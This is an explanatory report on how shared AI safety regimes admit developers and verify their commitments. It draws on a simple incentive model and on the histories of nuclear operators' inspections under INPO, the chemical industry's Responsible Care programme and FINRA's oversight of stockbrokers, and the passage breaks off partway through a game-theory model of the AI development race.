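# How shared AI safety regimes admit developers and verify their commitments

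## What a safety regime decides when a company joins

A shared AI safety regime is a set of safety rules that several organisations accept, together with whatever body runs it. It may be a pledge, an industry forum, a code of practice or a certification scheme. Its members can be frontier developers or deployers. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own products or work, whether or not they trained the model. Governments run or sponsor some regimes. Others are run by self-regulatory organisations, which an industry runs or funds to write and enforce rules for its own members, sometimes under a public regulator.

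Membership amounts to a claim about safety, and customers, governments and rivals may act on it. How much they should rely on it depends on what the company had to show, who examined the evidence, and what the company loses if the claim is false.

### Why competitors want common rules

An accident at one company costs its competitors money. Barnett and King cite earlier evidence from other industries in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of chemical firms' share prices. One drug maker's recall took 1 percent off a portfolio of 50 rival firms' shares. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Shares in electrical utilities fell after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

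The likely reason is that outsiders have trouble telling the firms in an industry apart. They then treat news about one firm as news about all of them, and regulators or boycotters may penalize the whole industry because finding the culprit is too hard. Such firms share a "reputation commons", an industry reputation that all of them benefit from and any of them can damage. None of this evidence comes from AI companies, but the mechanism requires only that outsiders be poorly informed. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that buyers can't directly judge the safety of a complex machine learning model, just as they can't for aviation software.

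The other motive is cost. Testing a system properly takes money and time, and sometimes means delaying or dropping a product. If being first to market is worth a lot, companies that spend on safety lose ground to rivals that do not, and so have a reason to cut back too. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would prefer that everyone keep to a decent standard, but each expects to do better by cutting corners. A common rule lets each company spend on safety in the expectation that the others will too. Askell and colleagues also note that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, in which case companies have less reason to cut corners. They argue that drug companies, which also race to market, have not cut safety to a minimum because liability, regulation and the market already make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell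 them.

These motives lead to different regimes. A company that fears losing ground needs to know that its rivals are spending money on safety, so it has reason to want checks, while one worried about the industry's reputation may be content if the public merely believes things have improved. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, an analysis of the US chemical industry's safety programme, King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members by influencing perceptions without fixing the underlying problem.

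### Admission, evidence and sanction

Admission is the decision that a company counts as a member, signatory or certificate holder. Sometimes a convenor makes it, typically a government that invites companies and collects their signatures. This is quick and brings in prominent companies, but it doesn't test them. Sometimes the existing members decide, which is peer approval: judgement of a company by its competitors, at entry or later. Competitors understand the technology better than almost anyone, but they also have an obvious motive to abuse the power. Pitofsky, writing from the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that self-regulation can give firms a hidden way to hurt rivals they could not beat in the market. He thought clear and fair procedures could help prevent this. One such procedure is to have staff decide using published criteria, although staff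 paid from members' fees are not wholly independent of the members. Finally, a statute can define a class of companies that are included without applying and cannot decline.

Strict admission keeps out the worst performers. King and Lenox observe that these companies have the most to learn from a programme's shared advice, because they have not yet made the basic improvements. A regime that exists to teach should probably let them in, but one whose badge is meant to inform customers should make them wait.

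The regime next decides what evidence to require. It can accept a self-declared commitment, which is a promise or statement of compliance that nobody outside the company has checked, or require verified conduct, which is behaviour that someone outside has checked against a stated standard. The checker may be an auditor, who examines the company's controls, or an evaluator, who tests its models, and need not be whoever admitted the company. A regime can require a check and still leave most of its terms open. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 calls for an independent auditor or evaluator, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method.

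A regime also decides how to sanction companies that break its rules. A sanction is any penalty for a breach, from public criticism to fines and expulsion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers making a company postpone certain development or deployment steps until it complies in key areas, which could hurt a company in a race more than a fine. Industry bodies have limited power to impose sanctions. Barnett and King note that in many industries antitrust law forbids a central body to control and punish its members, and a company that joined voluntarily can leave. Partly for this reason, King and Lenox think sanctions may have to come from "informed outsiders", people independent enough to be unbiased and close enough to know what happened.

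### What each grade of evidence can show

A signature is the weakest evidence. It shows that someone with authority was willing to sign for the company, and it gives employees, journalists and customers a text they can later cite against the company, but it doesn't show whether anyone inside changed what they do.

A published policy is a better, more detailed kind of self-declared commitment. In AI it is usually a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Twelve companies had one in May 2025, according to Homewood and colleagues. Outsiders can compare the frameworks, notice when a company weakens its own, and check the few promises about public acts, such as publishing a test report with each release. But most promises concern things that happen in private. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), public information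 rarely reveals the exact conditions of an evaluation, whether its conclusions hold more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Outside review of documents is the first check made by someone other than the company. Homewood and colleagues sort the material a reviewer could examine into four kinds. Structural information covers how a company intends to govern itself, for example its organisation charts. Procedural information covers how it turns those intentions into working rules, as in internal reports and system documentation. Operational information concerns whether people follow the procedures, and a reviewer gets it largely by interviewing staff. Technical information comes from the models and infrastructure themselves, including monitoring systems and code. A review of documents covers the first two kinds. It can establish that a procedure exists, that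 someone is responsible for it and that the paperwork is consistent, but not that the paperwork matches what engineers did on a given day.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which assesses whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it would keep the risks down. More access does not by itself close the gap between the two. A company that promised one weak test a year, and ran it, would pass the compliance review. Anyone who took that pass as proof of safety would be worse informed than before, and Homewood and colleagues list this false sense of security among the dangers.

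An audit with access to staff and systems adds operational and technical evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power and governance records, and to interview staff. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and to examine the whole organisation, since a model used only internally can still do harm. Homewood and colleagues cite evidence that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves in interviews.

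Confidence in an audit depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information and assess risks across the company. They could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and in January 2026 neither the third nor the fourth was technically or organisationally feasible. An audit available today can therefore catch carelessness and much shirking, but it offers much less protection against a company that sets out to deceive its auditors.

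Companies have honest as well as dishonest reasons to resist this access. Reviewers may learn about security weaknesses, release plans or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider from Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access stored data belonging to the bank Capital One. They judge such abuse unlikely and suggest logging what reviewers read, splitting duties among them and keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms.

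An evaluator who stays inside the company can notice changes between audits, such as someone switching off a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers alter models and the software around them and users change their habits. They would combine periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as safety culture with reviews after a major release or incident, and with automatic monitoring of what changes fastest. But a resident evaluator with no right to inspect training runs may learn less than a visiting auditor who has that right. Evaluators who stay a long time may also grow sympathetic to the company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors in general to disclose financial ties and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry, and these safeguards would matter a good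 deal here.

### When compliance pays

A small model connects evidence and sanctions to the question of who joins. Suppose membership is worth *b* to a company, in reputation, sales or freedom from stricter regulation. Complying costs *c*. The regime catches a cheat with probability *p*, and the cheat then loses *L*, which counts everything that follows from exposure, including any benefits of membership that it forfeits. A company has three choices:

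- join and comply, for a gain of *b* − *c*;
- join and cheat, for an expected gain of *b* − *pL*;
- stay out, for a gain of zero.

A member complies if *pL* is greater than *c*, because cheating then leaves it worse off than complying. If *c* is greater than *b*, a company would never comply, so it chooses between cheating and staying out. It stays out only if *pL* is greater than *b*.

With invented values of *b* = 20, *c* = 10 and *L* = 50, an ordinary company complies once *p* exceeds 10/50, or 0.2. Another company might have a compliance cost of 30, perhaps because its security is poor or because customers buy its product for its lack of safeguards. It would lose 10 by joining and complying, so it never complies. It still joins and cheats unless *p* exceeds 20/50, or 0.4.

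| Chance of detection (*p*) | Ordinary company (*c* = 10) | High-cost company (*c* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Joins and cheats | Joins and cheats |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Joins and complies | Joins and cheats |
| Above 0.4 | Joins and complies | Stays out |

In the middle row, most members may be behaving well, so the regime looks healthy on average even though it shelters the companies that should concern it most. This is adverse selection, the tendency of a regime with weak checks to attract companies that want its reputation without meeting its commitments. King and Lenox distinguish it from moral hazard, which arises when members adopt the outward form of a standard but shirk the effort. In the model, moral hazard disappears when *pL* exceeds *c*, but adverse selection persists until *pL* exceeds *b*, so a regime with a more valuable badge needs stronger checks.

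Expulsion alone cannot keep the high-cost company out. If a cheat can lose only the benefits of membership, then *L* is 20, the same as *b*, and even certain detection only returns the company to where it started, so it loses nothing by trying. Keeping it out takes a further loss, such as a fine, a lawsuit or a public disgrace, that leaves it worse off than if it had never joined.

The value of membership can also change. King and Lenox say a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" by making firms look alike, but only while outsiders cannot judge members for themselves. If customers learn that half the members cheat and come to value the badge at 10 instead of 20, compliance costs the ordinary company as much as membership brings in, and it has no reason to remain an honest member. Barnett and King give three conditions for preventing this. Membership must be too expensive for weak performers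 but cost good performers less than it brings them. A credible checker, usually a third-party auditor, must certify compliance. Outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual companies.

The model treats the cost of complying, *c*, as fixed, but in a race it depends on whether rivals comply. A company that complies while its rivals cheat pays for the tests and also loses ground, a problem that race models cover. One member's cheating can therefore lead others to cheat. If the lost ground raised an ordinary company's cost from 10 to 25, honest membership would turn from a gain of 10 into a loss of 5, and the company would behave like the high-cost one.

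Mistaken findings also weaken the incentive to join and comply. Suppose a review wrongly condemns an honest member one time in ten. With *L* at 50, an honest company expects to lose 5, which halves its gain from membership and raises the detection rate needed for it to comply from 0.2 to 0.3. Doubling *L* to 100 to deter cheating would eliminate its gain. Heavy penalties therefore need accurate reviews, which are difficult when the rules are vague. Askell and colleagues admit that their simple treatment of cooperation has a similar weakness, because real companies invest in safety by degrees, may fall short unintentionally, and may have signed agreements too vague for anyone to tell when a breach has occurred.

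Finally, *p* is the chance that someone looks, multiplied by the chance that looking uncovers the breach and the chance that the regime then acts. If those chances were 0.8, 0.7 and 1, *p* would be 0.56 and the high-cost company would stay away. If the regime acted on only half of what it found, *p* would fall to 0.28 and the company would join and cheat. A regime is most tempted to do nothing when the cheat is one of the largest developers, because expelling it would lose the regime much of its coverage and perhaps its funding, while the developer carried on outside the rules. Knowing this, such a company can discount the threat in advance, so the members whose accidents would do the most damage may face the lowest effective penalty.

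## Before AI: nuclear operators, chemical firms and stockbrokers, 1979 to the 2010s

A regime that cannot realistically expel its largest members needs another way to make them comply. Two of the three industries most often compared with AI development had one. US nuclear utilities submitted to inspections, and the reports went to the member's insurer and, in serious enough cases, to the government. Stockbrokers work under a law that bars firms from the trade unless they belong to the industry's association. Chemical firms started with neither mechanism, and economists have since measured how their pollution changed.

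### Nuclear operators

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Investigators blamed poor emergency training and badly designed instruments and alarms. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, writes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979. An industry committee decided that the problem was how utilities ran their plants and recommended a permanent institute to address it. According to an account published by the National Academies, executives from two utilities, Duke Power and the Salt River Project, led the committee that set it up. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December 1979, and every US utility with a nuclear plant joined.

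INPO sends people to inspect plants but has no legal power over its members. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses reactors and can shut them down. We know in some detail how INPO's inspections worked in the 1980s because Austin, the president of the Philadelphia Electric Company, sent the NRC a file on his company's Peach Bottom plant (Austin 1988). The file included a long letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, and notes by INPO's evaluators.

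INPO began an evaluation by sending a team of its own staff and "peer evaluators", experienced people on loan from other utilities, to visit the plant. They watched employees at work and compared what they saw with written objectives. One objective was that managers should monitor and assess the plant's activities. Where the plant fell short, the evaluators recorded a finding, noted whether the previous evaluation had found the same problem, and recommended a remedy.

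INPO then took its concerns to Philadelphia Electric's chief executive. Before the closing meeting in January 1986, Pate sent him extracts from the evaluators' notes, with the recurring problems marked in the margin, and told him that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". At the meeting, the team presented the results to the chief executive and chief operating officer. Pate also asked to see the two men privately about the overall grade. The lowest possible grade was 5, or "marginal". If a plant received a poor grade, a smaller team checked its progress a few months later, and INPO could bring the next full evaluation forward.

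At a closed annual meeting, INPO's president also showed the chief executives each utility's latest grade by name. King and Lenox point out that such a comparison embarrasses lagging companies even in private. The other companies had a reason to press a laggard to improve, because an accident at its plant could make them lose their own plants. Rees examines this mutual dependence in *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard history of INPO, and judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success.

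A bad evaluation could also cost a utility money. In 1984, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which insured Philadelphia Electric's reactors, asked the company as a condition of cover to have INPO send the insurer every evaluation report. An insurer that reads these reports can charge more or refuse to renew, which makes a poor grade hard for a utility to ignore even if INPO imposes no penalty itself.

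### Peach Bottom

All of this machinery was in place at Peach Bottom, and for more than two years it failed to change the plant's management.

In December 1984 INPO found clear signs of decline. Managers and supervisors were unwilling to confront poor work, and the people running the plant believed that head office would overrule them if they enforced higher standards. INPO returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant a 5. The company's executives were so defensive at the closing meeting that Pate sent the chief executive a special letter about it. In April 1986 he met the two top executives again, privately, to discuss an incident in which operators had mishandled the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. By June the NRC had made its own assessment and found "sloppy work practices and a sense of complacency". INPO evaluated the plant again in October 1986 and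 raised the grade slightly, to 4.

Lack of money was probably not the cause. The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert cites a report that repairs at the plant cost $400 million between 1981 and 1985, more than at any other nuclear plant in the country.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because General Electric engineers had reported that operators were sleeping on shift. Philadelphia Electric had hired six of these engineers and put one on each shift to make the operators more professional. The engineers first complained to the company's management, without result, and then went to the NRC.

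INPO had correctly identified the weak supervision and defensive management, but it seems to have learned how bad things were only after the shutdown. In December 1987 it asked to read the company's internal investigation, and the company refused. Pate telephoned the chief operating officer and insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The company then let one INPO manager read the material, a stack of interview records about seven inches thick, at its headquarters. Various witnesses described a control room in which everyone was asleep, operators playing video games on plant computers, rubber-band fights, and a crew that threw a quality inspector out of the control room and laughed about it.

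In January 1988, Pate then wrote to a committee of the company's board. He blamed senior management, which had disciplined people at the plant but nobody at head office, and he dismissed its reorganisation as the same managers in different jobs. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners, the top officials of the NRC and every member of the board. In the covering note to the NRC, Austin wrote that the letter raised "no new substantive issues", but he accepted full responsibility on management's behalf and reported that the company had hired 29 people from outside for its new nuclear organisation. Austin and the chief executive both left that year. The NRC fined the company $1.25 million and let the plant restart in 1989.

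INPO correctly diagnosed the problem 27 months before the shutdown and told the people who could have fixed it, but its low grades and private meetings did not move a management that was determined not to listen. The shutdown had much more effect because it made the problem expensive, and INPO's letter then made it hard for the board to blame the operators alone. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and King and Lenox count two occasions on which INPO chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. On one of those occasions, the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close.

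INPO's overall effect on reactor safety is harder to establish than its reputation suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that nearly all firms in concentrated industries join such programmes at about the same time, which leaves no outside firms for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the effect of those rules is hard to separate from INPO's. Rees had good access and gave a plausible account of how INPO's pressure worked, but had no comparison group of reactors outside INPO.

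### Chemical firms

Most chemical companies never joined their industry's programme, Responsible Care, so researchers could compare members with non-members. The programme followed a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. King and Lenox report industry polling that showed favourable opinion of US chemical companies falling from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Nash compared the environmental codes of several trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

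The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, which together listed over 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures and specialists a company should have, but not how much pollution was acceptable. The pollution code, for instance, called for ongoing waste reductions but let each company decide the amount. King and Lenox remark that a firm could have satisfied it by using less office paper.

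Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent in the results, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a persistent offender's membership but had never done so.

Responsible Care required member companies to make their safety and environmental policies public, but some did not. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign organisation rang 192 members' facilities in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered every question. In 1996 the association added a voluntary review by industry peers, but this was not an audit and did not look for breaches of the law. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, a quarter of the facilities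 were able and willing to give the information.

King and Lenox tested whether members nevertheless polluted less, using the annual reports of toxic chemical releases that US law requires from factories above a certain size. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to roughly 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. About 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They compared the members with the rest of the chemical industry.

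King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since a pound of a nerve agent does more harm than a pound of food colouring. They then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit in that year, since large plants emit more than small ones, and measured how far the facility's actual emissions were above or below the estimate. A firm's score was the average across its facilities, with the larger ones counting for more.

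Companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that did not. They also worked in dirtier branches of the industry and emitted more than comparable firms in the same branch. This fits the adverse selection that the theory predicts, but the firms that polluted most may instead have joined to learn how to pollute less.

The rate of improvement is therefore more informative than the starting level. Members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year in the main estimate, where one unit is a standard deviation of a facility's distance from its expected emissions. Over six years that would add up to 0.27, about a third of the typical spread between firms. By another calculation, non-members cut their emissions by about 11 percentage points a year more after 1990 than before, while the gain for members was under 2 points.

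The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the same period. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have pushed non-members to improve more than members, by drawing the attention of campaigners and regulators to firms outside the programme. They also concede that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

No study of this kind can observe what members would have done had they stayed out. King and Lenox therefore controlled for size, visibility, line of business and past emissions. They also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any fixed differences between firms. In that comparison, the slower improvement in members' relative emissions was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the evidence for a harmful effect was weak, but that they had found no sign of a good one.

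Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought that check could not show much, because so few firms changed their status during the period. It also depended on figures for changes in output that factories reported inconsistently. (A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.) They instead used an instrument, which is a factor that makes a company more likely to join but has no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. In their example, regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This makes it cheaper or more useful for Dow to join Responsible Care, and if it joins, all of its plants become members' plants. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana, so if its Louisiana plant gets cleaner, the programme is a good candidate for the cause.

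The method fails if Dow applies in Louisiana what it learned in New Jersey. That error would tend to make the programme look better than it was, though, and the results were still poor. In a draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution relative to employment. In several versions of the calculation, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to comparable plants. The researchers' final figures, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and show an estimated average increase of 15.9 percent in toxicity-weighted pollution, at a time when plants in general were cutting theirs by 4 percent a year. The size of the increase evidently depends a good deal on the sample and the measure, so it is less certain than the direction.

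King and Lenox had suggested that joining could make a company dirtier because membership reduces the pressure on it. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, later found something similar, with members receiving fewer planned government safety inspections and possibly more lenient ones. A facility's current performance does not trigger planned inspections, so members seem to have received some of this relief just for belonging.

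Accidents were an exception. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) applied a similar method to 2,963 plants and found, according to Li and colleagues, that members had significantly fewer accidents. An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its own equipment, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Good advice may be enough to change a company's behaviour when ignoring it would harm the company. This benefit seems to have been confined to the early years, since Li and colleagues could not find it in data from 1995 to 2010.

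### Compulsory audits and the puzzle of ISO 14001

When critics raised these findings, an official of the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the Council had already replaced the old codes with a modern management system. The Council also approved compulsory third-party certification in 2002.

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) gives a less flattering reason for the change. The law covered 13 percent of what Responsible Care asked of its members in 1988 and 75 percent by 2002, and companies saw less and less point in the badge. Under the new rules, accredited auditing firms had to examine each member's headquarters and facilities. Certification began in 2005, every member had to complete it by the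 end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years.

This gave researchers a natural before-and-after comparison. If members' emissions fell by 10 tons after 2005 and those of similar non-members fell by 8, researchers would attribute the other 2 tons to the audits. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts well for permanent differences between members and others, and for anything that affects the whole industry, such as a new law. It assumes that the two groups' emissions would otherwise have changed in parallel. Because companies still chose whether to belong, the researchers combined it with instrumental variables based on a company's other plants.

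The published study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Its companion, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic), covered 1,136 facilities and found no significant effect on accidents.

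These results rule out a large improvement but not a small one. Companies also knew from 2002 that they would be audited, and any that cleaned up early would make the change in 2005 look smaller than it was. But the most likely explanation for the results is that auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, while the company still chose the goals.

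The results of ISO 14001 weaken that explanation. This international standard for environmental management also certifies a management system without setting a limit on emissions. An outside auditor must approve a facility before it can hold a certificate. The chemical association modelled its own certification on the standard and offered a combined certificate for both. Potoski and Prakash compared more than 3,000 US facilities in 2005 and found that certified facilities reduced their pollution more than the others did. They allowed for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and they modelled the decision to seek a certificate together with its effects. Vidovic and colleagues count this among the two most systematic studies of the standard. The other, by Toffel in 2006, used a different method and reached the same conclusion.

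Other research on ISO 14001 is less encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite work by King and others that found no link between certification and lower emissions. Outsiders could learn little from a certificate except that a company was working on its management system. Vidovic and colleagues also cite Russo, who found the best results among early adopters.

Part of the answer may be who asks for the audit. A facility that seeks ISO 14001 certification chooses to pay an auditor, perhaps because it wants to improve or because a customer insists. Responsible Care's members had joined a trade association for various reasons, and the association later told them all to get certified. Potoski and Prakash tried to control for motivation, but no statistical correction does this completely. If motivation matters as much as this suggests, a regime that makes a successful voluntary audit compulsory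 probably won't get the same results from reluctant members.

### Stockbrokers

By law, a firm that wants to trade securities with the American public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so unlike a chemical company, it cannot resign and carry on as before. FINRA is a private, non-profit body that oversees more than 3,000 firms and is funded mainly by its members' fees. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form associations that would police their own members under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The largest of these associations merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to form FINRA.

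Admission takes months. The applicant files a business plan and evidence about its owners, finances, record-keeping and supervision of staff. FINRA's own employees interview the applicant and judge it against published standards, so competitors do not vote on its admission. If the owners or senior staff have certain kinds of disciplinary history, FINRA presumes it should refuse, and the applicant must show why it should be admitted. FINRA can also admit a firm on condition that it stays out of some lines of business. A firm can appeal an unfavorable decision within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

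Members must get FINRA's approval again before a major change of ownership or a significant expansion of their business. This stops a company from joining as a small, simple firm and then becoming one that FINRA would not have admitted.

Individual brokers must also register and pass examinations. Federal law disqualifies people with certain records, such as a felony conviction in the past ten years or a ban by another regulator. A firm that wants to employ such a person must ask for permission and usually has to promise closer supervision. Anyone can look up a broker's record for free.

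FINRA's rules oblige members and their staff to produce documents and give testimony, and it can ban a person from the industry for refusing. This addresses the problem INPO faced when Philadelphia Electric refused to hand over its interviews. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. In a contested case, a panel normally consists of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, so peers help decide discipline, though not admission. Penalties range from a reprimand to a fine, a suspension or expulsion. In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, then its largest penalty.

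The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules, and it inspects FINRA and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. This oversight is part of what makes FINRA's power lawful. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled on a challenge by Alpine Securities, a firm that FINRA was trying to expel through a fast-track procedure. The court held that FINRA probably could not expel the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Because membership is compulsory, expulsion puts a firm out of business, and the judges doubted that a private body could do that on its own.

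The brokers' regime has nearly everything that Responsible Care lacked, but its record is still mixed. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member for decades while he ran an enormous fraud from the same company. Madoff had also chaired the Nasdaq stock market, which FINRA's predecessor then owned. FINRA argued afterwards that the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which lay outside its authority. The SEC did have that authority and had received detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too. A review commissioned by FINRA's board found that FINRA staff had also passed up several chances to investigate Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit.

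*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) examined the records of all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, but many soon found work at another firm, often one that already employed a high proportion of past offenders. Since 2022 FINRA has been able to require a deposit from firms with unusually bad records or restrict their activities, but the study's data end in 2015 and so cannot show whether this has helped.

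The brokers' regime is good at keeping known offenders on record and, when it chooses, at closing firms. It has been much less reliable at discovering what well-connected members are hiding, the kind of failure that would matter most in AI.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, who co-wrote the chemical study, suggests that effective programmes share three features: a threat from outside the industry, such as regulation or campaigners; clear and impartial checks on compliance; and a forum in which members can revise the rules. INPO had all three, and so does FINRA. Responsible Care added impartial checks in 2005, but its measured results did not improve. The checks may have covered the wrong things or needed a stronger threat behind them, but the studies can't show which.

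Members of INPO and FINRA also had no practical alternative to membership, a shared feature missing from King's list. The law required brokers to belong to FINRA. A nuclear utility could in theory have left INPO, but it would have had to explain why to its insurer and the NRC.

Some of this applies well to AI. Rees thought INPO's small membership helped, and even fewer companies build frontier AI. Bhardwaj argues that these companies have also become hostages of one another. He notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an AI standards body similar to FINRA.

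The comparison between nuclear operators and AI developers is weakest on competition. Utilities in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices that regulators approved, so an engineer from one could spend two weeks inside another's plant without learning anything that would win customers. A utility that stopped to retrain its operators also did not lose customers to a rival. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and a visiting peer might learn what the host most wants to protect.

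Inspection is also easier when there is something physical to count. Bhardwaj concedes that nuclear material is easier to track than algorithms, and that a reactor is harder to hide than a model's weights. Peer evaluators could also draw on long experience of running reactors, and they needed no new research to recognize that an operator asleep on duty was a problem. It is much less clear what an evaluator should look for in a developer's training run, or how much of it would count as negligence.

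FINRA's experience is also a poor guide to overseeing a handful of companies to prevent an accident that may happen only once. Brokers make millions of similar transactions, which leave records, and some customers complain. A regulator can learn from small frauds how to spot larger ones, and it can tolerate missing some. When these comparisons became popular, the US government had no agency for AI like the NRC of the 1980s, with the power to enter a laboratory and order it to stop.

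The chemical studies were possible only because Congress had required factories to publish their emissions every year, whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox warned that similar research would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no comparable duty to report a common measure of harm. If members of an AI safety regime improved more slowly than non-members, as happened with Responsible Care, outsiders would have no series of figures that showed it.

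## Models and proposals for AI developers, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 AI developers had no common safety regime that researchers could study empirically, as economists had studied Responsible Care. Researchers instead used game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They asked when rival developers would keep to a safety rule, and what would happen if companies could punish each other for breaking it. By 2023 other researchers were designing institutions.

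### When caution pays

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, imagine two companies that each choose whether to develop AI carefully or cut corners. Each company's result depends on both choices, so it faces four possible outcomes. If *q* is the chance it gives to its rival being careful, it does better by being careful itself when

*q* × (both careful) + (1 − *q*) × (careful alone) > *q* × (careless alone) + (1 − *q*) × (both careless),

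where each bracket stands for what the company would gain.

The condition becomes easier to meet in five ways. A company can trust its rival more, which raises *q*, mutual care can bring greater rewards, or being careful alone can do the company less harm. The company can also gain less from carelessness when its rival is careful, or when its rival is careless too. A fine for cutting corners reduces both of these gains, while sharing safety research reduces the disadvantage of being careful when rivals are not. Letting outsiders see more of a company's work helps its rivals trust it. Askell and colleagues suggest doing this in small steps, since a company that opens up a little loses little if nobody reciprocates. They also suggest rewards specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware.

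Developers find it harder to cooperate when they are nearly tied, because saving a little time can decide who leads. With such races in mind, OpenAI promised in 2018 to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

Companies that expect to deal with each other for years have another reason to cooperate, because each can retaliate later if another doesn't. Askell and colleagues therefore think their one-round game is probably too pessimistic. But they concede that very rapid progress would make the real race more like a single round.

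### A race with a prize at the end

The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has worked with several co-authors on a model in which the race does have an end. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, describe two companies competing to dominate a market. A safe company advances one step per round. An unsafe company skips the precautions and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The race is *W* steps long, and the winner takes a prize *B*, or half of it in a tie. In every round the companies also share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds, and a safe company pays *c* for its precautions. If an unsafe company wins or ties, it has a probability *r* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. (The letters have different meanings from those in the earlier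 model of membership.)

A company's average gain per round is then:

| Its own conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | *B*/2*W* + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| Unsafe | (1 − *r*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *r*) × (*sB*/2*W* + *b*/2) |

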